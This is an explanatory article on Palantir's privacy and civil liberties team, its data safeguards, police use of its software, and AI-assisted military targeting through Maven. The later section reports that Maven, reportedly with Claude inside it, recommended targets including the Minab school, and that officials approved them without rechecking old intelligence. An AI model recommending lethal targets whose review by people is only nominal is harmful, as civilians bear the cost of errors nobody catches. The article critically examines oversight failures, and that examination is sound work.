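# Palantir's Privacy and Civil Liberties team and its positions on AI ethics

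## Palantir's Privacy and Civil Liberties team

Palantir Technologies is an American company that sells software for combining and analysing data. Its customers include armies, intelligence agencies, police forces, health services and private firms. The company's Privacy and Civil Liberties engineering team (the PCL team) builds safeguards into the software, advises on its use, and speaks for Palantir on privacy, human rights and the ethics of artificial intelligence. Courtney Bowman leads the team. Much of the argument about the team concerns how far a group inside a software company can limit what powerful customers do with the product.

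### The company and its platforms

Peter Thiel, Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen, Joe Lonsdale and Nathan Gettings founded Palantir in 2003. In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm affiliated with the CIA, invested about $2 million early on. The company spent two years revising its software to suit analysts from the intelligence agencies. Thiel later described the aim as reducing terrorism "while preserving civil liberties".

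Palantir has since grown well beyond spy agencies. In 2025 it had revenue of $4.48 billion and 4,429 employees, and its customers have included the US Department of Defense, Britain's National Health Service (NHS), Airbus and Morgan Stanley. According to Alcazar, a company blog, Palantir had 954 customers at the end of 2025, and the twenty largest brought in an average of $93.9 million each per year. On those figures, the twenty would account for roughly two fifths of Palantir's revenue, so dropping even one would be expensive.

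A customer usually brings Palantir its own records, spread over many systems that do not work together. In its privacy whitepaper, Palantir (2024) describes Foundry, its general data platform, as the engine that joins these records. Foundry arranges them in what the company calls an Ontology, a layer in which rows and columns become objects that a specialist recognises, such as a machine or a transaction, together with the actions a user can take on them. Gotham, the platform for intelligence, defence and police work, often runs on top of Foundry, as does AIP (Artificial Intelligence Platform), which lets customers apply AI models to the same data.

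The Intercept's *How Peter Thiel's Palantir Helped the NSA Spy on the Whole World* (2017) described a 2010 demonstration in which the software that became Gotham charted the flow of weapons through the Middle East. It did this by combining equipment lot numbers, manufacturers' data and the locations of Hezbollah training camps. None of those sources alone would show the route. Combining records also creates a privacy problem, because records that reveal little about a person separately can reveal a great deal together. Palantir often sends engineers to work in the customer's offices, which brings it closer to the daily use of its product than most software vendors are.

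### History, staff and tasks of the team

Lonsdale, who left Palantir's management long ago, wrote that the founders worried early on about what they were building. He wrote that they decided the system should keep an audit log of who did what and when, which nobody could delete and which senior officials could use to "watch the watchers". They also set up a civil liberties group to help customers protect data and use it lawfully. Lonsdale, who was defending the company against protesters, places this years before the 2010s. The known appointments came later. John Grant joined as the company's first "Civil Liberties Engineer" in September 2010, seven years after the founding, according to Lawfare's author page *John Grant*, and Bowman joined the same year.

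Palantir's account of its motive has changed little. In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, Palantir (2026) recalled that when it started, most people thought security had to come at the expense of privacy. The company rejected that trade-off and still holds that good engineering can give an agency the analysis it needs while restricting who sees what.

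In a job advertisement, Palantir describes the PCL team as a mix of software engineers, data scientists, lawyers and applied ethicists. The team works with the company's security, legal, compliance and data protection staff, and mainly turns legal and ethical principles into platform features. One such feature, purpose justification, requires users to give a reason before a sensitive action and records that reason. Bowman and Grant explain the thinking behind these controls in *The Architecture of Privacy* (2015), which they wrote with two others.

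Palantir (2022) describes how such a control works for one customer, a large European telecommunications company. The company needed personal data for customer support, but EU law allowed it to process only what was necessary. It used a Palantir tool to hide sensitive values by default, down to individual table cells. The software decrypts a value only after an employee records a purpose, which happens several thousand times a day. The example shows a safeguard working in an ordinary business setting, for a customer that wanted to comply with the law. Palantir does not report how many of the recorded purposes anyone later checks.

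Members of the team also join customer projects. Basil Jennings, the team's UK lead, worked in the group that helped the NHS with its pandemic response and vaccination platforms, according to the Open Data Institute's profile *Basil Jennings*. In a letter to Amnesty International, Palantir (2020) said that PCL staff also train the company's field engineers to notice and flag human rights, civil liberties and ethical concerns on sensitive contracts. So the first person to see a problem may be an engineer whose main job is to make the customer's project succeed.

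Before joining Palantir, Grant spent nearly a decade as an adviser in the US Senate, earned a law degree at Georgetown while working there, and served on the staff of the committee that oversees homeland security. At Palantir he advised customers on data protection and later worked with the training department on its Ethics Education Program. All employees receive training in privacy and ethics when they join, and they repeat mandatory courses on security, privacy and compliance every year.

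Bowman had a more technical background. He earned degrees in physics and philosophy at Stanford, then worked for several years at Google on quantitative analysis, auction design and pricing, according to O'Reilly's author page *Courtney Bowman*. At Palantir he first worked with police, criminal justice, health and social services agencies that wanted to share information. An older profile, the University of Haifa's *Courtney Bowman*, lists him as co-director of the team. He is now Global Director of Privacy and Civil Liberties Engineering, and RegHorizon's profile *Courtney Bowman* describes him as a frequent commentator on AI ethics.

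Bowman also answers the company's critics. He signed the 2020 letter to Amnesty and the 2026 letter to EFF. In another letter, to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Palantir (2025) rejected allegations about its work in Israel and described how it examines human rights risks. So the same office looks for harm in Palantir's contracts and defends those contracts in public. A spokesman who knows the software can give better answers, but an official who has just told the public that a contract is sound will find it harder to report problems with it.

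The team's place in Palantir's hierarchy is unclear. In its human rights policy, Palantir assigns the PCL team, "among others", human rights due diligence, which is the continuing duty to find, prevent and account for harm to human rights. The policy does not name an executive or board committee that the team reports to, and it gives the team no explicit right to veto a contract. In its response to Bowman's 2026 letter, EFF complained that Palantir had not explained how often it reviews its contracts with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), who reviews them, or how findings reach the board.

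### The advisory council

In 2012 the company added an outside group of academics and consultants, the Palantir Council of Advisors on Privacy and Civil Liberties. Chris Hoofnagle, a council member and law professor at Berkeley, told The Christian Science Monitor that the council met four times a year (*Trump stirs apolitical Silicon Valley*). He called the Palantir staff "devoted and hardworking" and said they cared about civil liberties.

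According to The Intercept, Palantir described the council as "advisory only" and said that any decisions the company made after consulting the members were "entirely our own". Omer Tene, a privacy scholar and former member, told the outlet that members heard about customers and forthcoming products and gave opinions on how to set them up to minimise privacy concerns. He did not mention advising Palantir on whether to do the work at all.

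Outsiders cannot easily judge what the advice achieved. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement, though Palantir said they could discuss anything the company had not marked as confidential. When The Intercept asked about Palantir's work for the US National Security Agency and its British counterpart, Tene said he knew of no specific project for either agency and could not say whether intelligence work had caused tension in the council. Every other current or former member either did not reply or declined to comment, citing the agreement. It is therefore unclear whether the council objected to the work or never heard about it.

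### Data processor and human rights policy

Palantir holds two positions on its responsibility for what customers do. One comes from data protection law, which distinguishes the controller, who decides what personal data is used for, from the data processor, who handles it on the controller's instructions. In its privacy statement, Palantir describes itself as "solely" a data processor when customers use its products on personal data. The customer owns the data, decides who may see it, and chooses what to do with the results. Palantir also says in its human rights policy that it is not a data broker, and that there are legal, ethical and privacy limits on how far it can watch what customers do.

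In its human rights policy, Palantir supports the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, and names security, privacy and freedom from discrimination as the rights most relevant to its business. The company also commits to asking first whether a technology is appropriate or necessary for the problem, and holds that decisions that could significantly affect people's rights should not be left solely to machines.

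Palantir lists four ways of limiting the risk that a customer will do harm:

- It designs privacy protections into the products.
- It examines a customer before work begins, using criteria for industries, countries and capabilities that it will not touch.
- It reviews new uses of the software by existing customers.
- It responds to claims of misuse, with measures that run from contract terms to ending the relationship.

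Under the policy, Palantir has "walked away from opportunities" that made it uncomfortable. Bowman went further in the 2026 letter, writing that the company "regularly" turns down work that does not fit its values and treats legal duties as the minimum for its risk assessments. He also argued that a company protects rights better by working with the institutions that can violate them than by staying away. This argument has some force, since an agency that loses Palantir as a supplier may buy a system with weaker controls. But it is hard to test, and it could justify almost any contract unless the company can say when engagement should end.

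In *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows* (2025), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued that Palantir's account of its role directly contradicts its human rights policy. The Center quoted a 2020 post on Palantir's blog, "We act as a data processor, not a data controller", and read it as an attempt to disown what customers do with the software. Under the UN principles, a company must assess the harm its business may do, act on what it finds, track the results and be open about how it manages the risk. Amnesty International (2025) says that under the same principles a company should avoid causing harm itself and use its leverage to reduce harm directly linked to its products through its business relationships. A supplier can have that duty even if it is only a processor under data protection law.

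The Center asked Palantir for human rights impact assessments before and during government contracts, contract terms that define forbidden uses, continuing checks on how customers use the tools, and public disclosure of high-risk contracts as far as secrecy allows.

Palantir does not seem to have replied to the Center directly. The closest thing to an answer is the 2020 letter to Amnesty, written five years before the objection. In it, Bowman wrote that the company's point about not owning data was not meant as "an abnegation of responsibility", and that choosing customers and supporting their work carried "earnest and real moral obligations". Taken at face value, this removes the flat contradiction, because the processor argument then settles who controls the data but not what Palantir owes the people the data describes.

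The remaining practical disagreement is mostly about monitoring. Palantir's policy commitments "do not extend to our customers", partly because of its limited role in their use of the software. Palantir has a fair reason for restraint, since a vendor that inspected every search in a hospital or an intelligence agency would itself threaten privacy. But the Center's proposals include independent oversight and technical limits that block or flag prohibited uses, and neither would require Palantir to read its customers' files.

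Investors have since pressed the demand for impact assessments. In February 2026 the New York City Comptroller, in *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026), asked the independent directors to commission an outside review of the company's work for the Department of Homeland Security, including ICE. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a Catholic order, then put a proposal for a published assessment to the annual meeting in June. In the proposal, which appears in PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*, the order objects that the company does not disclose whether it conducts such assessments. Palantir opposed the proposal, according to the Global Sisters Report, saying that an assessment would provide no "materially useful information" and citing its duties of confidentiality. Among shareholders who are not insiders,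 56% voted in favour, according to a statement the order published after the meeting (Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, 2026). That figure is not the overall result, which includes insiders' votes.

### Three questions about the team's influence

Palantir says that it refuses work, and in 2020 Bowman told Amnesty that the company had declined contracts with ICE's deportation branch and with the US border agency because of human rights concerns. The company has not explained who makes such decisions, or whether the PCL team has ever prevailed over colleagues who wanted the business. A refusal that the team brought about and that cost Palantir money would be significant evidence that the team can stop a contract.

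The controls described above, which customers use, suggest that the team can shape the product. But administrators at the customer choose which actions require a justification and what form it takes, and Lonsdale wrote that those running the system "can change the policy as they see fit". A harder test of the team's influence is whether any safeguard stays in place when a customer wants to switch it off.

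Audit logs help an investigator detect misuse only if somebody reads them, and Palantir expects the customer's own compliance officers and outside regulators to do so. The company promises to act when it learns of claims of misuse, so it depends on a journalist, a court, an employee or the customer to report the problem, and the customer may be the party at fault.

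## The Architecture of Privacy and the safeguards it describes

*The Architecture of Privacy* (O'Reilly, 2015) is a 224-page introduction to building software that protects personal data. Courtney Bowman, Ari Gesher, John Grant and Daniel Slate, who wrote it, met through Palantir. In the preface, they thank the company's engineers for building many of the systems they describe, but add that the book does not represent Palantir's views.

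### Thesis, readers and structure

"The Architecture of Privacy" argues that engineers can build privacy protection into the core of a system, where it works better than protection added late in development. It also argues that lawmakers have options besides allowing or banning a technology, because engineers can offer a range of technical controls and a law or an internal policy can then require particular ones. The title is a tribute to Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar known for arguing that software code regulates behaviour much as law does.

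*The Architecture of Privacy* is for beginners, including engineers who worry about a new product but will not spend ten years studying case law, and lawyers or officials who cannot read code and want to know what to ask programmers for. Help Net Security's review strongly recommended the book to academics and policymakers who want to learn what to ask for.

O'Reilly lists thirteen chapters in four parts. Part I defines privacy and discusses data collection, with case studies of Google's Street View cars, which gathered WiFi data by mistake, and of a location database on the iPhone. Part II covers access to data, and Part III covers oversight of the people who have access. Part IV applies the techniques to invented products, such as a secure messaging app, and describes the job of a privacy engineer. According to the review, *The Architecture of Privacy* calls for others, preferably from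 outside the company, to challenge this engineer's views.

*The Architecture of Privacy* says that software does not protect privacy automatically, since people must configure the controls and act on what the logs show. Its chapter on personal data adds that privacy controls are useless on data that an organisation collected irresponsibly. The introduction to Part I acknowledges, however, that most of the book deals with data after collection. Paul Ohm, a law professor with a computer science degree, writes in the foreword that engineers can turn a flow of information up or down, but need lawyers, shareholders or their own consciences to tell them which flows are wrong.

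### Access limits

Palantir's European telecoms customer had to keep personal data from its support staff unless they needed it. Suppose a subscriber calls about a disputed payment, and the support agent needs to see the subscriber's bank account number. Palantir's whitepaper describes the controls that would apply.

Protection starts before the call, when the company loads its records into the platform. An administrator can scan them for anything the company has defined as sensitive. The administrator then attaches security markings to the data, down to a single cell in a table if necessary. A marking determines which users can open the data, and it stays in place when somebody transforms the data for another use. The agent can therefore open the subscriber's account but not, for example, the company's staff files.

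Administrators can also tie access to a purpose by defining one, such as resolving billing complaints, and linking it to the data the work requires. An employee applies to join the purpose, and the permission can expire. *The Architecture of Privacy* calls time-limited access "data leasing", according to the University of Pennsylvania's catalogue entry.

The bank account number itself remains encrypted. An authorised person can reverse encryption, whereas hashing is irreversible and would leave the agent unable to help. For statistical work, which doesn't require names, the software can apply k-anonymity, which hides a record unless at least k − 1 others share its identifying properties. With k set at 5, an analyst would see a subscriber's age and postcode only if at least four other subscribers shared both. Palantir concedes that people may remain identifiable even in generalised data, and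 Ohm writes more bluntly that data can be "useful or perfectly anonymous but never both".

Access limits stop employees from browsing data unrelated to their work. They fail when an administrator overlooks a sensitive column or, to save trouble, gives a whole department access. They also do little to stop an employee who has proper access but a bad motive. Administrators are a risk too, because they can change the permissions. In its chapter on security architecture, *The Architecture of Privacy* recommends dividing powers between different roles so that privacy does not depend on one class of users behaving well.

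### Purpose justification

The agent now asks to see the account number. In its chapter on data revelation, *The Architecture of Privacy* distinguishes a right to know, which access limits establish, from a need to know, which depends on the task. A Palantir tool called Checkpoints checks for that need by interrupting the request and requiring a reason. Depending on the company's settings, the agent ticks a box or writes a sentence. Here the agent types that the subscriber disputes a payment, and the software decrypts the number and stores the reason.

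Requiring a reason for a lookup discourages idle curiosity and leaves evidence for later. But the reason may be false. An agent who looks up a former partner can type "disputed payment", and a reviewer would have to compare the entry with the company's call records to discover that it was false.

Such checks would take a lot of staff time, because Palantir reports several thousand decryptions a day. If a reviewer needed two minutes for each of 3,000 reasons, one day's entries would take 100 hours, or a full day's work for more than twelve people. In practice, a company would have to check a sample or look for unusual patterns, such as an agent who decrypts far more numbers than colleagues do.

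The design also has to satisfy two conflicting aims. *The Architecture of Privacy* calls for protections that users hardly notice, because people find ways around cumbersome ones. But Palantir wants a checkpoint to make users consciously acknowledge that they are opening sensitive data. A prompt that staff see dozens of times a day can easily become a reflex, like accepting cookies on a website.

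### Audit logs

The log entry for the call shows who opened the number, when, and what reason they gave. Palantir's logs are append-only, so the software can add entries but not rewrite earlier ones. The platform archives them within 24 hours, and customers usually feed them into a separate security monitoring system. Palantir says logging is automatic, whereas an administrator has to set up markings and checkpoints. Logging is therefore the safeguard in the book that is hardest for a reluctant customer to avoid, although the customer still decides who reads the logs.

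Logs deter misuse if users expect somebody to read them. Bowman and colleagues list several obstacles to effective auditing, including scale, readability and missing context. An entry showing that an agent opened a record means little to a reviewer who cannot tell what the record contained or what the agent did next. *The Architecture of Privacy* also distinguishes reactive auditing, which typically follows a complaint, from proactive auditing, which looks for misuse that nobody has reported.

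Logs are themselves sensitive because they can contain names and email addresses, and in a police force they can reveal whom a detective is investigating. Palantir therefore tells customers to restrict access to them. Restricting access is sensible, but it also reduces the number of people who might notice misuse.

### Retention and deletion

Once the company has settled the dispute, it may no longer need the subscriber's bank details. The company sets a retention period, after which Palantir's software deletes the data. By then the account number may be in several tables, a merged customer profile and a backup. The software records data lineage, meaning where each piece of data came from and which later datasets use it. An administrator can use this record to delete the number from the later datasets as well as the original. The software logs the deletion and any change to the retention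 rules.

Nobody can misuse or steal data that no longer exists. In the introduction to Part III, *The Architecture of Privacy* calls removing data the "ultimate oversight decision" because it returns control to the person the data describes. The safeguard fails when a customer keeps data for years in case it proves useful. Removal is also unlikely to reach a copy that an employee has exported to a spreadsheet outside the platform, which is a good reason to put a checkpoint on exports.

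EU law gave the telecoms company a reason to use these controls, but a police force may see more value in collecting data widely and deleting little of it.

### The Los Angeles police

The sociologist Sarah Brayne studied the Los Angeles Police Department, which began using Palantir in 2011. For *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), she interviewed and observed 75 people over two and a half years. The region had more than 1,300 trained Palantir users. In one case, the software helped police investigate thefts of copper wire from three places. They searched licence plate readings for a car that had been near all three at the right times, and found the one involved.

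Brayne found that people who had never had contact with the criminal justice system were also "in the system", although LAPD and Palantir employees often told her otherwise. Plate readers photographed every passing car, and an officer could chart a suspect's siblings, lovers, colleagues and housemates and receive alerts about them. The department had added foreclosure records, and staff were working on adding customers' details from pizza chains. Customers give their address to have a pizza delivered, so using it for policing would be the kind of change of purpose that purpose limits exist to control.

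Officers also filled in a card about anyone they stopped, with space for the names of companions. These cards were among the first data to go into Palantir. Operation LASER, a programme that ranked people by points, gave five points each for such things as a violent criminal history or known gang affiliation, and one for every police contact. A stop for jaywalking therefore raised a person's score, which made another stop more likely. Access limits could not have corrected this, because the officers had permission to see the data. The problem began with data collection, which the book covers only briefly.

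Purpose justification assumes that users have a reason before they search. Brayne writes that officers in Los Angeles could justify a search in hindsight, once the data had confirmed their suspicion. A Palantir lawyer told her that investigators rarely find a "smoking gun" but can now build up a sequence of events.

Brayne's book *Predict and Surveil* (2021) discusses the logs. Christopher Slobogin's review in the online law journal Jotwell quotes Brayne's remark that "not one person I spoke with could identify a single instance" of an audit of Palantir use. Audits may still have taken place, and practice may have changed since the research ended in 2018. But the prospect of an audit is unlikely to have worried officers who had never heard of one.

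One detective told Brayne that a national system recorded how often other users had looked up a name, and that he treated repeated searches as grounds for suspecting that person. "Just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught," he said. The police were less willing to be tracked themselves, and the automatic locators in patrol cars were off because the officers' union objected.

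Even a well-kept log could record every step of a search without showing that a guess was wrong. The Intercept's *How the LAPD and Palantir Use Data to Justify Racist Policing* (2021) describes Brayne watching a Palantir engineer search for a hypothetical man in a black four-door car. The engineer narrowed 140 million records to 13 people, partly by guessing the car's age and the man's build. When Brayne asked what happened if the system produced a false match, the engineer answered, "I don't know."

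In 2018 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, persuaded the city's inspector general to audit the police department's use of technology. Operation LASER ended the following year.

US law set few limits on the searches. In Brayne's account, privacy statutes mostly apply when data is collected. Each police technique is lawful when used separately, so the combination is lawful too, even if it reveals as much as a search that once required a warrant. In *Dye in the Cracks* (2021), Brayne adds that the exclusionary rule, under which courts reject unlawfully obtained evidence, checks the police at one point in time, while data can be reused many times.

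### The German Constitutional Court

German law is stricter about analysing data that the police already hold. Police in the state of Hesse used Palantir software, under the name Hessendata, to analyse personal data automatically. GFF, a German civil liberties group, and three other organisations challenged the state law that allowed this. On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the provision in Hesse and a similar one in Hamburg were unconstitutional (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023).

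In the headnotes to its judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court treats automated analysis itself as an interference with informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how others use information about them. This affects everyone whose personal data goes into the analysis. How serious the interference is depends partly on how intrusive the original collection was, and the rules on using data for a new purpose still apply. The police should use the technology only where an "identifiable danger" exists, according to DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023).

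Palantir's safeguards alone cannot answer this objection. If the analysis includes a witness's details, it interferes with the witness's rights even when the officer has permission, gives a truthful reason and leaves a complete log. Lawmakers must first decide what kind of danger justifies a search and which data it may include. Software can then help enforce those limits, for example by using markings to keep witnesses' data out of searches meant to prevent crime.

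Reuters' *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says* (2023) described the ruling as a win for Palantir's critics, but the ruling did not ban the company's software because the court was judging state laws. Hesse had until 30 September 2023 to change its provision, according to International IDEA's *Police use of surveillance software ruled unconstitutional* (2023).

According to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023), Bavaria's interior ministry took the ruling to permit automated analysis in principle. On the day of the judgment, the article reports, interior minister Joachim Herrmann promised a legal basis for VeRA, a new search and analysis system for the Bavarian police. German police forces were still using Palantir in October 2026, according to *Palantir* (2026), an article in the magazine of Amnesty International's German section.

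Palantir's general position is that customers and the law should set the limits, and that its software makes them enforceable. In the whitepaper, the customer's own investigators decide whether a user broke a law or a policy, and the customer holds the user to account. This fairly describes what happened at the telecoms company, where EU law set the rule and the customer chose to apply it. The approach offers little protection where the law is permissive and the customer does not check, as in Los Angeles.

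It also understates Palantir's own influence, because the company designs the product and can choose its default settings. It could, for instance, deliver police systems with purpose justification switched on, and leave customers to explain to their overseers why they wanted to switch it off. Palantir already makes one such choice for customers by making logging automatic.

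## Responsible AI principles and human control in military targeting

Besides privacy, Palantir's AI principles cover whether to use AI for a task, how to test it, and when a person should make the decision. They matter most in military targeting, where a wrong decision can kill civilians.

### Seven steps and eight themes

In 2023 the US Department of Defense asked companies for ideas on responsible AI through Tradewind, its programme for buying AI from industry. Palantir (2023) recommended a framework of seven steps:

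1. "Don't solve problems that shouldn't be solved." Some tasks are unsuitable for AI because they violate legal or community norms, or because mathematics cannot capture what matters. Palantir's example is predicting people's sexual orientation from their faces.
2. "Select Features Responsibly." A developer may have good reason to use race or gender in studying a disease, but not in predicting bravery in battle.
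3. "Methodically Assess and Address Sample Bias." Developers should check how well the training data represents the world, correct it if they can, and document any bias that remains.
4. "Carefully Monitor Outcomes." Developers should check whether the results are worse for some groups of people than for others.
5. "Ensure Auditability, Explainability, and Interpretability." The system should keep logs, and a competent lay person should be able to follow an explanation of how it works.
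6. "Wherever Possible, Keep Humans in the Loop." AI should generally assist human decisions rather than replace them, because every model makes mistakes.
7. "Promote Multi-Stakeholder Engagement." Legal, policy, technical and operational staff should take part from the start.

The sixth step allows human oversight to be removed, but Palantir writes that anyone who removes it should do so with "the utmost gravity" and should know who will answer for a failure. The step does not list any decision, such as the decision to kill, that must always stay with a person.

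The framework is also advice to the Pentagon rather than a promise by Palantir, and Palantir states on the cover that the document creates no warranty. The framework leaves AI programme administrators to judge whether AI suits a problem, although Palantir's human rights policy commits the company to asking that question itself.

For product design, Palantir recommends labelling data that came from AI and making users acknowledge the limits of such data before they can open certain tools. It also recommends workflows in which a person must act before an AI result is "promoted" into a product that others may use, for example in targeting. This should stop an uncertain AI result from becoming accepted as fact as it passes between offices. But a hurried analyst could meet the requirement to act by clicking a button without checking the result.

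Palantir's *AI ethics and governance*, part of the current documentation for AIP, refers to eight core themes, including fairness, explainability, reliability, traceability, collaboration, accountability and human-centred design. Palantir matches each theme with tools that let customers, for example, compare a model's accuracy across demographic groups or return to an earlier version when a new one fails.

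Palantir offers "mandatory human review points at critical decision stages". Checkpoints, the tool that prompts users for a reason, can also require a person to approve a decision suggested by AI. But the customer decides which stages are critical. Palantir tells customers to configure approvals to match their own "governance structure", and says fallbacks "can be built into applications". An army can therefore leave out a review point when it configures the system, though any it includes may be mandatory for the officers who use it.

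### Bowman's evidence to the House of Lords

On 20 April 2023, Bowman gave evidence on the company's view of human control to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). He described models that search satellite images for potential targets and pass them to people, who then decide. This saves time, which he called one of the most valuable resources in war.

Bowman said people must decide because the law of war requires value judgments. Under the principle of distinction, an attacker must tell military targets from civilians. Under the principle of proportionality, the attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Software can measure a situation and make recommendations, he said, but value judgments are "functions of moral human agents".

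Bowman told the committee that operators need training and will struggle to make sound decisions if they do not understand a system's limits or the confidence level of its results. He said designers must also work out "the appropriate moment for a human to step into the loop". He added that all data is biased and that someone has to keep validating its quality.

Other witnesses disagreed about how long human control would last. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, called "meaningful human control" the last trench in a "long retreat" from having a person make each decision. He also warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgment without enough thought. Keith Dear, a former intelligence officer then at Fujitsu, argued that if machines make fewer errors than people under pressure, it would be unethical not to delegate to them. He said many of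 the worst incidents in combat happen because people overloaded with information miss a crucial fact.

Bowman's position is attractive because it offers a way to reduce overload and still leaves the decision to a person. Civilians should be safer if commanders use the time saved to examine each target more closely, but if they attack more targets instead, each one may get no more attention than before.

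### How Maven turns data into targets

Palantir is the main builder of the Maven Smart System, the US military's data and targeting platform. The system analyses data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status that helps secure long-term funding.

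The Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite imagery, typically produce targets for airstrikes. They build databases of these targets in Maven, a former senior defence official said in RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Specialists decide whether to designate a building as a target. If the Defense Intelligence Agency's information is old, intelligence officers should check it against newer imagery or data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of a New York Times article. In the arrangement Bowman described, a person then decides whether to attack.

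Accounts differ on how much of this work Anthropic's language model, Claude, did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. According to the Oman Observer, Claude worked with Maven but did not directly create targets. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has since said that the Pentagon has already replaced Anthropic's AI, with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

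O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, with Maven's help, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that both countries' militaries were using the platform, according to five people familiar with the matter.

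The speed does not prove that human approval was a formality. At ten minutes each, 21 officers could review 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift. Many targets will also have been on lists long before the war, leaving plenty of time to check them. But former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as their programmers intended, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, said that militaries use such systems mainly to produce as many potential high-value targets as possible. Using the saved time this way undermines Bowman's argument.

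### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was on the same block as a Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to RSN's article, the building had once been part of the military compound but apparently became a separate, walled-off school between 2013 and 2016.

Death tolls vary. Iranian officials counted at least 165 dead civilians, most of them children, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the toll at about 180. The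 Associated Press reported that over 100 children were killed, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), while The Decoder gives an estimate of 120.

Explanations of the mistake have changed as more officials have talked to reporters. In March, an unnamed official said that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that the military had opened a formal investigation (Michigan Public, 2026). The Oman Observer reported that investigators were already examining whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame.

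According to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times, investigators identified two central failures: the military missed a note from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, and its computer systems did not exchange information. A letter to the defence secretary, published by Senator Kaine's office, dates the analyst's concerns to 2019 and says the military nevertheless kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

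In July CNN reported, citing three sources, that for the sake of "expediency" officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, and the sources said that bypassing them had directly contributed to the strike.

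Bloomberg's report in September shifted attention back to AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. In October, retired general David Petraeus said that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

These accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials, but they do not contradict each other. Maven could have recommended the school because an old record described it as part of a military base, and officials could then have approved the recommendation without checking that record. If so, both the software and the people failed, and knowing whether a human made the final decision does little to explain the deaths.

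### When human approval is a real check

A person who approves a target protects civilians only if they can discover that the proposal is wrong. At Minab, this required recent imagery or the analyst's note. An officer who saw only the official record would presumably have seen a military building, and studying the same record for another hour would not have helped. Repeated approval may even have made matters worse, because a target that several people have validated looks safer than a new one.

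The person also needs permission to slow the process down. If CNN's sources are right, somebody had designed a warning for this problem, and officials decided they could not accept the delay. Palantir could reasonably respond that software cannot help a customer who ignores it, but it had already described a stronger safeguard in its 2023 advice to the Pentagon, a workflow that stops until a person acts. A strict version would hold back any target with old intelligence until an analyst attached a recent image and confirmed what the building was.

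Commanders may want to override such a block when a missile launcher is about to fire or move. Striking a building that has stood in the same place for years is rarely as urgent. The software could allow overrides for mobile targets and require a senior officer's signature for fixed ones, particularly those near homes, schools or hospitals.

The Pentagon could also measure whether its reviewers exercise judgment by counting how often they reject Maven's proposals and occasionally inserting a proposal it knows to be wrong. A low rejection rate alone would be ambiguous, because the proposals might be good. Reviewers who regularly approved the planted errors would be showing the automation bias that Payne described.

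Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment within a week of the strike. Months later, its leaders had still not ordered the third, a review of the intelligence. The commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Without such a rule, officers could go on using the same databases and habits for thousands more strikes while the investigation continued.

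### The replies and the November white paper

The US government has said little about the substance. A White House spokesperson, Anna Kelly, said that the investigation was continuing and that the United States "does not target civilians", RSN reported. She denied intent, whereas most of the reporting describes carelessness. In May, the head of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said that the investigation was "coming to an end". By early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Pentagon had not formally released any findings, the Associated Press reported.

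According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by TIME magazine, Palantir denies direct responsibility for the strike, though the military used its technology to carry it out. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir response to the use of generative AI in conflict contexts*, a spokesperson gave the company's broader view by quoting its statement on AI ethics, which treats AI as "a tool among other tools" and calls for an ethics that covers "the full contexts of its use".

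Palantir can use this argument to place the final decision, and much of the blame, with the military. But Maven is used alongside old databases, unconnected systems and warnings that officers can dismiss. Palantir's software ought to prevent failures like the one in which a note never reached the people choosing targets.

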